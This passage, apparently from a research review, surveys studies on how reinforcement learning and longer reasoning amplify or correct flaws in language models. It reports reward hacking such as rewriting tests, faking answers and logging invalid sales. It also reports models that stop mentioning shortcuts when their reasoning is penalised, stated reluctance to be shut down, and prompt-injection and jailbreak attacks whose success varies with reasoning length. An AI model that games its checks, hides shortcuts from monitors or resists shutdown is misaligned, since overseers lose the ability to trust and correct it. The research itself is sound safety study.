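Each round moves the policy by at most 1.8 nats, so no single round looks extreme. A check after the first round can even show the flaw becoming less common. With the earlier evaluator that is fooled by one flawed answer in five, three rounds of n = 4 change the flaw's frequency from 5% to 3.9%, then 15%, then 47%.

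*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) derives a similar result for image generators and other models that produce outputs by gradually removing noise. If each training round starts from the previous policy, probability concentrates on whatever the reward model scores highest. The paper recommends adding a term to the training objective that ties every new policy to the original one.

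Real training doesn't copy search perfectly, and a flaw too rare to appear in the samples can't spread. But selected data can pass on a flaw even if it contains few examples.

### A test that let cheating through

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) followed such a flaw from selected training data into later reinforcement learning. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. Because the model can change both files, it can pass by solving the problem or by rewriting the test to accept anything. The researchers could also check separately whether the model had solved the original problem.

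Researchers collected about 16,000 attempts by o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to build training data. In about 1.2% of these, o4-mini had cheated, usually after failing to find a solution. The filter kept these attempts because they passed, while removing those in which o4-mini failed without cheating.

Other models were then trained on this data, and at first they almost never cheated. They next went through reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Within 100 steps, cheating was rising in some of the models, and it eventually exceeded 96% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Neither of these two had learned to cheat during the same reinforcement learning without the contaminated data. In an initial test of eight models without that data, only two learned to cheat.

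The cheating rate varied a lot between models. Llama3.1-8B saw the same examples, but its rate stayed close to zero, and two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time. Khalifa and colleagues suspect differences in earlier training but did not establish the cause.

Qwen2.5-7B also cheated more often when it always took the most probable next token (96.3% of problems) than with ordinary sampling (85%). By then, cheating was its typical answer, so searching for probable text made cheating more common.

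### A bias that comes with better answers

A flaw that tends to appear in good answers can also spread, even if the evaluator has no preference for it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model so that, for prompts containing the words "can you", its better answers tended to mention "AI". They had GPT-4.1 rank the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the rankings.

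Best-of-16 with this reward model raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 20% to 60%. Reinforcement learning and training directly on the preferences both raised it to almost 100%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it was not biased towards the word. But the rankings recorded only which answer was better, not why, and the reward model learned to favour the word as well.

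Best-of-n increased the bias with each of four independent reward models, even though all four scored answers without "AI" higher when the content was similar. This happened because the biased answers were better in other ways. When Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer equally good, the bias stopped growing. With a slight difference in quality, best-of-16 raised the bias from 11% to 33%.

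The same method amplified nine other biases, including sexism, AI self-preservation and the promotion of particular brands. In each case the researchers had built in the link between bias and quality, and they say it is unknown whether such links arise in normal training. But their results show that checking a reward model with matched pairs can miss the effect, so an operator also needs to check whether the policy's best answers share an unwanted trait.

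### Updating the evaluator between rounds

Flaws compound fastest when the evaluator stays the same. Developers often retrain the reward model before the next round, using new preferences collected on the latest policy's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four such rounds with a small language model, using a larger reward model in place of human judges.

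Overoptimization decreased with each round, because the reward model learned from answers it had previously scored too highly. Training on the preferences from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

The starting point for each new policy also mattered. Restarting from the original policy was reliable but lost earlier progress. Policies that continued from a later version often failed to recover from early overoptimization, so improving the evaluator did not necessarily remove what the policy had already learned.

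Hahm and colleagues tried the same approach on their AI-mentioning model for five rounds, returning to the original policy each time. The bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. Its growth slowed in the fourth and was much weaker in the fifth. By then, many of the new comparisons were between two biased answers, so they did not train the reward model to favour the bias. But answer quality also improved more slowly.

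The two experiments differ in what the new preferences could correct. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the judge gave low scores to answers that merely exploited the reward model, so each round exposed the reward model's mistakes. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the judge correctly preferred the better answers, but those answers happened to contain the bias. More preferences of that kind reinforce the bias until nearly every answer has it.

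Training signals from another language model can fail in a similar way. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates answers and a teacher model scores them. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ranks the student's answers by the teacher's score before training. In one pairing of models, the highest-ranked answers were the most often correct. In another, the teacher gave high scores to rare, defective answers, and training made them common. This ranking takes little compute and can help detect such problems in advance.

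When a model is its own teacher, the teacher can also get worse. *ReSAIL* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly train on their own experience, where the version acting as teacher gets extra information. With two existing methods, performance sometimes collapsed over successive cycles. The teacher's success rate fell even when the tasks and the extra information stayed the same. Choosing more carefully which steps to learn from, and training the model to keep its earlier ability as a teacher, raised success in the final cycle by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

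### Training pressure on visible reasoning

A training signal can also change how visible a flaw is. One such flaw is a shortcut, a way of getting the reward without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when the text of a model's reasoning can affect its reward.

Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

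The fall in open discussion therefore greatly overstates any improvement. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it did mention fell by only about a tenth.

If a grader penalizes shortcuts it sees in a model's reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcuts or by not mentioning them. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports the view that penalizing the reasoning led the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run, though the evidence comes from only two runs.

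## Longer reasoning, mistakes and manipulated inputs

With best-of-n or tree search, an operator can replace a weak evaluator without changing the policy. In extended reasoning, the same model proposes and judges each step, so a blind spot can lead it to make a mistake, approve it and build on it in the rest of the text.

Models find it harder to correct their own text than someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handle the same error in their own output and in text from another source. The blind-spot rate, its measure of the gap, was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reported an average rate of 64.5% across 14 open models. In that study, adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the rate by 89.3%, so the models could often find the error but usually didn't check for it.

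Even a mistake the model has noticed can do harm, because it stays in the text that later steps build on. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) took reasoning that had led to wrong answers and deleted the attempts the model had already abandoned, and accuracy rose substantially. Tree search avoids this problem because it starts again from a clean position after leaving a bad branch.

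### Two ways to vary the length

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied the length of nine models' reasoning in two ways, looking for tasks on which the models did worse when they reasoned for longer.

The controlled method sets a reasoning budget, the amount of text a model may write to itself before it answers. For most models, the prompt included a phrase such as "think harder" and a maximum number of tokens. OpenAI's models have built-in settings of low, medium and high. The models followed these requests only loosely, but they wrote more when the budget was larger. The researchers compared average accuracy across budgets.

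In the natural method, the prompt doesn't mention a budget, so the model determines the length. The researchers drew five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared accuracy across the ranks, from the shortest answers to the longest.

The controlled method shows what happens when an operator asks for more reasoning, while the natural method shows only whether a model's longer attempts at a question are worse than its shorter ones, not whether the length causes the errors. A reader of the LessWrong post *Inverse Scaling in Test Time Compute* suggested that confusion might cause both. The comment was about the controlled experiments, but those compare averages between budgets, so the objection mainly affects the natural ones.

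### Distractors, grades and puzzles

The simplest task was counting. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, followed by one to five irrelevant statements and a question about how many fruits there are. The answer was always 2. One set of 2,500 questions used mathematical statements as distractors and another used snippets of Python code.

With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer, under both methods. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors under the natural method, but its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers set the budget. The largest drop in the study is therefore also the one most open to the objection about confusion. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, perhaps partly because it wrote less. With Python distractors and a set budget, Opus 4 fell to about 80%,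 R1 showed no significant change and o3 improved.

The reasoning texts show that the models started on the distractors, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractors. The base policy had proposed the right answer, but the model rejected it based on its own judgement, much as a tree search with a weak evaluator can discard a good branch.

Gema and colleagues also disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. One question gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The models often recognised the paradox and applied its complicated solution. With a set reasoning budget, adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3, apparently because the distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

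In a second task, the models predicted 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours. With larger reasoning budgets, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Prediction errors grew with the budget for Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini, while Qwen3-32B improved and several other models showed no clear trend.

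Adding 8 or 16 other students and their grades to the prompt as examples largely fixed this. Every model's predictions improved, and for eight of the nine models the size of the budget no longer made a noticeable difference. The models used the examples to find similar students, so they could check their reasoning against those students' grades.

The third task was a set of 200 logic puzzles, in which clues determine who has which property on grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8. Under the natural method, longer answers were less accurate for Opus 4, o3 and R1. In the longest ones, the models tried one hypothesis after another and reversed sound deductions. The limit of 16,000 tokens does not explain the drop in accuracy, since solving the largest grid directly takes about 6,400. Results were mixed when the budget was set. Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered as the budget grew. For o3, the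 results were mostly noise, except that more reasoning helped on the 8 × 8 puzzles, which were the only ones without distracting clues.

Longer reasoning did no harm on four standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, and little harm on an older collection of tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. The researchers designed their own tasks to provoke failures, so the results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

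### Whether length causes the errors

Feng and colleagues had ten models answer 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 16 times each. They compared each answer only with the same model's other answers to the same question, so differences in question difficulty could not affect the result. For most models, answers with shorter reasoning were more often correct, and the link was clearest on hard mathematics. *Re²* (2026) found the same pattern with 128 answers per problem.

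Feng and colleagues found, however, that the share of steps in abandoned attempts predicted correctness more consistently than length did. Choosing the answer with the lowest such share among 64 candidates raised accuracy by up to 10% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, more than choosing by length did. This suggests that long reasoning is often wrong because it contains more failed attempts, which cause errors in later steps.

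Reasoning can be too short as well as too long. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length made little difference on questions that a model nearly always or almost never solves. On the rest, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as the model's average correct answer to that question, or slightly shorter, and it fell when the reasoning was shorter or longer than that.

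Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 312 long answers from a 32-billion-parameter version of R1. The model explicitly reconsidered its work in 71% of them, and these were 12% less accurate than the others. But the two groups of answers were to different questions, and a hard question gives a model more reason to reconsider.

A more direct test is to interrupt a single line of reasoning. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, requiring an answer after every reasoning step. They called it harmful overthinking when the final answer was wrong but an earlier one was right. The table shows the accuracy of one of the models, VL-Rethinker, on three benchmarks.

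| Benchmark | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopping at the first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 70.5% | 73.0% | 84.9% |
| MMStar | 62.7% | 63.0% | 76.7% |
| AI2D | 82.4% | 83.6% | 90.7% |

The difference between the last two columns is the share of questions on which the model had a right answer and then lost it. On MMStar this was 13.7%. Reasoning raised overall accuracy there by only 0.3 points because the model lost almost as many right answers as it found along the way.

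Nobody can build a system that matches the last column, because knowing when to stop requires the answer key. As with coverage, a question counts as solved if any of many attempts is right, so some of the intermediate successes could be luck. The rate of harmful overthinking was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 24% on open ones. If luck were the main reason, the rate should be higher on multiple-choice questions, since they are easiest to guess, so pure guessing is an unlikely explanation. However, a model that wavers between two worked-out answers would produce the same result.

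Common early-stopping methods removed up to half of the redundant reasoning but did not reduce harmful overthinking. In 4,842 harmful cases, Caldarella and colleagues found mostly faulty logic and reinterpretations of the image, with few calculation errors. They also found harmful overthinking in text-only models. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) likewise measures wasted length and lost accuracy separately, since a method can reduce one without the other.

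### Distractors in later models

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added irrelevant material to 11 benchmarks: a random document, an unrelated conversation or a hard distractor, which is a text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Hard distractors lowered the average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 77.8 to 48.0 and that of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 72.0 to 50.2. When distractors were present, accuracy also fell as reasoning grew longer, in line with the counting experiments.

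The damage varied greatly by task and, on the AIME 2025 problems, by model. Hard distractors there lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by only 3 points, but a newer version of R1 dropped from 76.0% to 41.4%. Tools such as document search improved results on clean inputs and worsened them on noisy ones. The models relied on what the tools returned, and an early misreading then affected the next search.

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested models on reference texts that contained stray instructions. Turning reasoning on made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters worse at ignoring these instructions, but helped larger models built from many specialised subnetworks. Size may explain the difference, although the larger models also had a different design. Lee and colleagues tested only models from 2025, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how the best current systems would perform.

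### Consistent and random errors

Repetition cancels only random errors, so it matters which kind of error longer reasoning produces. Hägele and colleagues measured this with a quantity they call error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. They use the decomposition

error = bias² + variance

Suppose two coding agents each pass half of a project's tests on average. The first always passes the same half, so its errors are consistent and its incoherence is 0. The second has a 50% chance of passing each test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average error per test is 0.5, of which 0.25 is bias² and 0.25 is variance, so its incoherence is 50%. Trying again can fix the second agent's failures but not the first's.

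The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Longer reasoning tends to go with harder questions, so they also split each model's answers to the same question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

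Raising the reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chance to backtrack and correct itself. As in the puzzle experiments, length is a worse sign when an answer happens to run long than when the operator asked for a longer one.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest ones. A similar effect appeared in small networks trained to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

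When errors are mostly random, these results favour several separate attempts over one very long one. But the grades experiment shows that reasoning can also create consistent errors. Opus 4 shifted weight towards sleep and stress across the whole set of students, and averaging its predictions would preserve that shift. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets, for which they believe training had not given the models a badly wrong objective. When training does give a model such an objective, they expect consistent errors to dominate.

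### Adversaries and clear rules

The distractors discussed so far were accidental or added for an experiment. An adversary chooses them to cause a particular failure and can try again if the first attempt fails. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more reasoning protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini from such attacks. The models were not trained against the attacks for this study.

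In the main tasks, the prompt contained a mathematics problem and a marked passage that the model was told to ignore. The attacker controlled that passage and tried to make the model give a specific wrong answer. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour, and others used a second model that learned from its failed attempts. In most of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. It fell similarly when the attacker planted instructions in a web page.

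More reasoning did not always help at first. When the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack succeeded more often as the amount of reasoning increased, and only later less often. With very little reasoning, the model could not carry out the attacker's instructions either.

When models were asked for harmful information, more reasoning made them safer almost steadily against a fixed collection of known attacks. But an attacking model that could reword its requests usually succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how long the target reasoned. It could remove the signs of bad intent and ask for general information that also has legitimate uses. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules, which more reasoning cannot resolve. The automatic grader counted answers as harmful that the model's own policy may have allowed.

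Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 23 at the highest. The researchers then tried the successful prompts at the other levels. The prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19–21% at the top three. With 80 prompts per level, the differences among the top three could easily be due to chance.

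Zaremba and colleagues also found the familiar difference between the amount of reasoning requested and the amount the model actually did. At every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in the typical case. In some of those cases the model was stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker could try to cause deliberately. An attacker can also try to make the model reason less, which worked well against o1-mini and less well against o1-preview. An operator can at least watch for unusually short or long reasoning.

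### When the reasoning itself counts

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They cut the reasoning off at the budget and added "Wait" if the model was about to stop sooner. They measured robustness as the share of attacks that failed.

The results for final answers agreed with those for o1. QwQ-32B's robustness to planted instructions rose from about 35% to 75%, and its protection of a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusal of harmful requests stayed roughly flat across the models.

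When the researchers checked the reasoning instead of the final answer for the forbidden material, the trend reversed. For a 14-billion-parameter version of R1, robustness against planted instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000.

Wu and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Suppose each token has a probability of at least p of being forbidden, whatever came before it. A text of L tokens then contains forbidden material with probability of at least

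1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has the same independent 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something forbidden, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. The assumption may fail, since a model that has firmly decided to refuse may have almost no chance of writing anything forbidden afterwards. But some of the increase with length follows from counting any leak as a failure. Later text can correct a wrong answer, but it can't remove a secret the model has already written down.

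The paper describes this as the effect of letting attackers see the reasoning, but the attackers did not use what they saw to improve their attacks. The definition of a failure changed instead, so the two trends do not contradict each other. If a model writes out a planted instruction, decides to ignore it, and gives the right answer, that is a success under the first measure but may be a failure under the second.

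Which measure matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues say that planted instructions in the reasoning matter little in practice if the final answer is sound, but a leaked secret or dangerous instructions are harmful whether they appear in the reasoning or the answer. Hiding the reasoning offers some protection, but participants in a public contest got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least 10 times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

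Hiding the reasoning does not help if the model can act while it reasons, because later reasoning can't undo an email the model has already sent. In a simulated test where models could call outside software while reasoning, the share of attacks that one model resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. This evidence is preliminary because none of the models had real tools built in.

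### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

More reasoning protected o1 much less when the attack was in an image. On a set of pictures with small changes designed to fool image-recognition systems, the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39%. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that extra computation helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model must make sense of an input before it can apply a rule to it.

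They tested this on the same 200 images with models that differed in how much they had trained on attacked images. The table shows accuracy without and with step-by-step reasoning. The two large models chose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30.

| Model | Training on attacked images | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
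| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |

Reasoning helped the two specially trained models as much on attacked images as on clean ones, while the other three gained only about half as much or less. The differences are small in absolute terms. With reasoning, LLaVA got 13 more attacked images right than without it, and FARE got 19 more.

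A second experiment varied how much an attacker could change an image. The attacker adjusted the image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, and the experiment measured how many steps this took. Repeating a defensive instruction up to five times provided the extra computation. When the attacker could make large changes, the repetition raised the average number of steps from 25 to 63 for Delta2 but only from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE. With smaller changes, which kept the images closer to ordinary ones, FARE's average rose from 19 to 27. The FARE comparison supports the hypothesis more directly, because the model stayed the same and only the strangeness of the input changed. However, the result may not apply to longer reasoning, because repeating an instruction is not reasoning.

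The test closest to the o1 experiments used InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length about images. Thousands of tokens of reasoning significantly improved its robustness only after the researchers trained its image-processing part on attacked images.

### Testing the explanation against the other results

McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis fits the contrast within the o1 results. More reasoning helped a lot against the text attacks, most of which used ordinary language that the models could read. It helped little against the altered images, which were unlike normal training data.

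One of the o1 experiments fits the hypothesis less well. In some tests, the attacker fed the model numerical inputs far from those of any real token, instead of words. Under the hypothesis, reasoning should have helped little against these inputs, but Zaremba and colleagues found that it still helped in nearly all tasks. A strong enough attack of this kind continued to work. Familiarity with the input therefore seems to affect how much reasoning helps, but it is not a strict requirement.

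Familiarity is not sufficient either, since reasoning did not help against reworded requests for harmful information, which are in plain language. Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a safe response: the model must separate instructions from data, there must be a rule for the case, the model must know the rule, and it must be able to apply the rule to an unusual input. Their experiments and the hypothesis about training data concern only the last requirement. The hypothesis also cannot explain the reversal that Wu and colleagues found, since the models and inputs were the same in both measurements.

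The need for a clear rule may also explain why distractors in the counting task did more damage as reasoning grew longer, while planted text in the o1 experiments did less. The distractors and the planted text were both in familiar language, but o1 had been told to ignore a marked passage, so further reasoning could return to that instruction. Wu and colleagues likewise attribute the improvement they saw to the explicit instructions in their prompts. In the counting task, the prompt did not mark the distractors as irrelevant, and the models tried to use everything they had been given.

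This comparison spans different models and tasks, and nobody has yet tested it by adding such a rule to the counting questions. Results from Lee and colleagues suggest that instructions alone may not be enough for a small model. With hard distractors, changing the prompt raised Qwen3-4B's average score only from 24.6 to 25.0. Reinforcement learning raised it to 31.5 when only correct answers were rewarded, and to 33.4 when the model was also rewarded for picking out the useful information in its reasoning.

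## Longer reasoning and unwanted aims

Distractors and planted text can make a model fail at a task it would otherwise do well. A different kind of flaw is a tendency to pursue something the developers don't want, such as a high test score by any means or the model's own continued operation. Longer reasoning might weaken such a tendency or help the model act on it.

### Two arguments about deliberation

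The argument that reasoning corrects bad tendencies has four premises:

1. A model's first response sometimes follows a bad habit, such as inventing an answer when the data are missing.
2. The model has also learned rules against this behaviour and can foresee the harm it does.
3. Text the model has already written changes the probabilities of what comes next, so writing down a rule or a harmful consequence makes the bad action less likely.
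4. When a rule conflicts with a high score, the model's own judgement favours the rule.

The argument that reasoning amplifies bad tendencies starts from training:

1. Training rewarded high scores, so the model's judgement favours plans that are likely to score well.
2. In some tasks, the highest-scoring plan is one the developers did not intend.
3. Finding that plan takes several steps, such as reading the code that grades the answer, so a model that answers at once often misses it.
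4. A model that reasons for longer considers more plans.
5. It also has more room to write down reasons why the unintended plan is acceptable, and these make the bad action more likely.

The two arguments agree that written reasoning influences what follows. They disagree mainly about what is favoured by the model's judgement, which is the evaluator in this kind of search. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes two similar possibilities. More reasoning should reduce cheating if models cheat by instinct and reason in broadly sound ways, but it could increase cheating if they cheat on purpose.

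A test of whether longer reasoning causes misconduct has to set the amount of reasoning, because misconduct can itself make reasoning longer. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models wrote more reasoning when the prompt told them to answer untruthfully. The reasoning sometimes included checks that the chosen answer was false, or discussion of whether the instruction was a test. A model's longest answers could therefore contain the most misconduct even if length doesn't cause it.

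### Stated answers about shutdown and honesty

Gema and colleagues controlled the reasoning budget on 15 safety questionnaires as well as on their counting and puzzle tasks. In a typical question on self-preservation, the model reads that its developers have a better assistant and plan to unplug it, then answers whether it is okay with that. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which the model accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek R1.

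Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged a preference for continuing but discussed it in practical terms. With 16,384 tokens, it often used emotional language to describe a reluctance to stop, while questioning whether the preference was real or simulated.

This is weak evidence for amplification in general. Gema and colleagues chose to focus on this questionnaire because its trends were clear, and most of the other questionnaires showed flat or noisy results. On some questions about accepting correction, several models did worse with reasoning than without it, but longer reasoning made little further difference.

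The change in Sonnet 4's answers also has more than one explanation. The short denials could be a stock response from training, and the long answers could be the model elaborating on a question that invites self-examination. Neither kind of answer shows what the model would do if someone tried to shut it down. A model's answers can also look better than its actions. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code but disavowed cheating when asked about it.

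Reasoning improved models' stated answers to questions about honesty. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's work, and correcting the mistake costs the employee a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The models either chose at once or first wrote a set number of sentences, from 1 to 64.

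Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option in about 80% of cases. Reasoning made honest choices more likely in all three open-weight model families, and longer reasoning generally helped more. Reasoning also helped Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but the size of its reasoning budget made almost no difference.

Under the correction argument, this happens because the models write down good reasons for honesty and then follow them. To test this explanation, Yuan and colleagues cut off a Gemma model's reasoning before it revealed the decision and had Gemini 3 Flash predict the decision. The predictions were right for 97% of the honest decisions but only 53% of the deceptive ones. Many deceptive decisions therefore followed text that gave no sign of them, often a balanced list of pros and cons.

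Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so almost any disturbance, including reasoning, tends to move the model towards honesty. When they reworded the question, sampled again or added noise to the model's internal activity, deceptive answers changed more often than honest ones.

The result from sampling again is less informative than it looks. If a model answers each question twice, independently, it is as likely to switch from deceptive to honest as from honest to deceptive. If honest answers are four times as common overall, deceptive answers must therefore change at four times the rate of honest ones, whatever the reason. Forcing the model to choose after every sentence of its reasoning gives better evidence. In a sample with equal numbers of switches in each direction, the model stayed with the honest option for longer stretches than with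 the deceptive one.

If this explanation is right, reasoning works here somewhat like majority voting, which removes errors that are less common than the right answer. Reasoning would then protect only models that already tend to be honest. Yuan and colleagues also measured only which option a model recommended, and they note that the model might act differently under pressure.

### Training models to reason over written rules

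Developers can try to make the premises of the correction argument true through training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studies deliberative alignment, a method Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model filters the results. Developers then remove the rules from the prompts and train a model on the reasoning and answers that passed the filter, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself. Reinforcement learning often follows.

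Pathmanathan and Huang used seven teacher models to train six student models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and tested the students on harmful requests. Some of the students were larger than their teachers. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, most of which also contained reasoning. A larger teacher did not always produce a safer student.

Many of these failures were random. The researchers drew eight answers to each request, and for a significant fraction of the requests that had first received an unsafe answer, more than half of the eight were safe. They then used best-of-8 to choose among the answers. The table shows the average change in attack success rate on three benchmarks, relative to a single sample.

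| Rule for choosing among 8 answers | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity least like the original model's | −28% | −31% | −35% |
| Most confident answer | +46% | +76% | +87% |

The first rule works because unsafe answers tended to resemble the student's behaviour before safety training. It also lowered scores by about 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. The second rule made the models much less safe, because the most confident answers were more often unsafe. So the same model, trained with the same rules, became safer or less safe depending on how the search scored its answers.

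These experiments did not vary the length of the reasoning. They show that a model can learn to reason about rules and still break them, which is evidence that the second premise of the correction argument is not enough without the fourth.

### Misconduct at different effort levels

Actions are a better test than questionnaires. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues showed that reasoning models may tamper with a chess game instead of winning it fairly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that this was a single toy setting, and built eight of their own. They count an action as specification gaming if it scores highly but is not what the developers or users intended.

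In one setting, a model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The model games the test if it submits an invented answer without mentioning the problem. In another setting, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. For Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. The other models used their built-in settings.

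All six models in this comparison gamed the tests more often at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. If effort made no difference and the models' results were independent, all six rates would rise by chance 1 time in 64. The effect was strongest for OpenAI's models.

The average hides large differences between settings. Every model had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming. In the sales setting, more effort reduced gaming for the Claude models but increased it for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

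The two Claude models also ran without reasoning, and their gaming rates were highest or tied for highest in that setting. Each argument may hold over a different range of reasoning lengths. A little reasoning may suppress a bad habit, while a lot may help the model find new ways to raise its score. But switching reasoning on may also change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to length.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that cheating rose more clearly with effort. Their models read descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound, and had to find a short rule that explained the labels, such as "trains with a red car go east". A model could cheat by listing the eastbound trains by name, which a simple check of the labels would accept. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, because renaming makes a list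 of names fail but doesn't affect a real rule.

| Reasoning effort | Shortcuts by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|
| Low | 0 |
| Medium | 32 |
| High | 84 |

GPT-5 sometimes made its list look like a rule about individually named cars. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks, produced no shortcuts.

A training experiment supports the first premise of the amplification argument. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with the simple check and the other with the check that renames the trains. Only the first copy learned to take shortcuts. This shows that training with an exploitable check can teach a model to take shortcuts, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini took them more often at higher effort.

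Models may have used the shortcuts as a last resort. Across all models, 458 of 498 shortcuts came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. At low effort, a model might submit a wrong rule, which fails the simple check. With more effort, it may look for a real rule, fail to find one, and fall back on a list, which is also a failure but passes the check.

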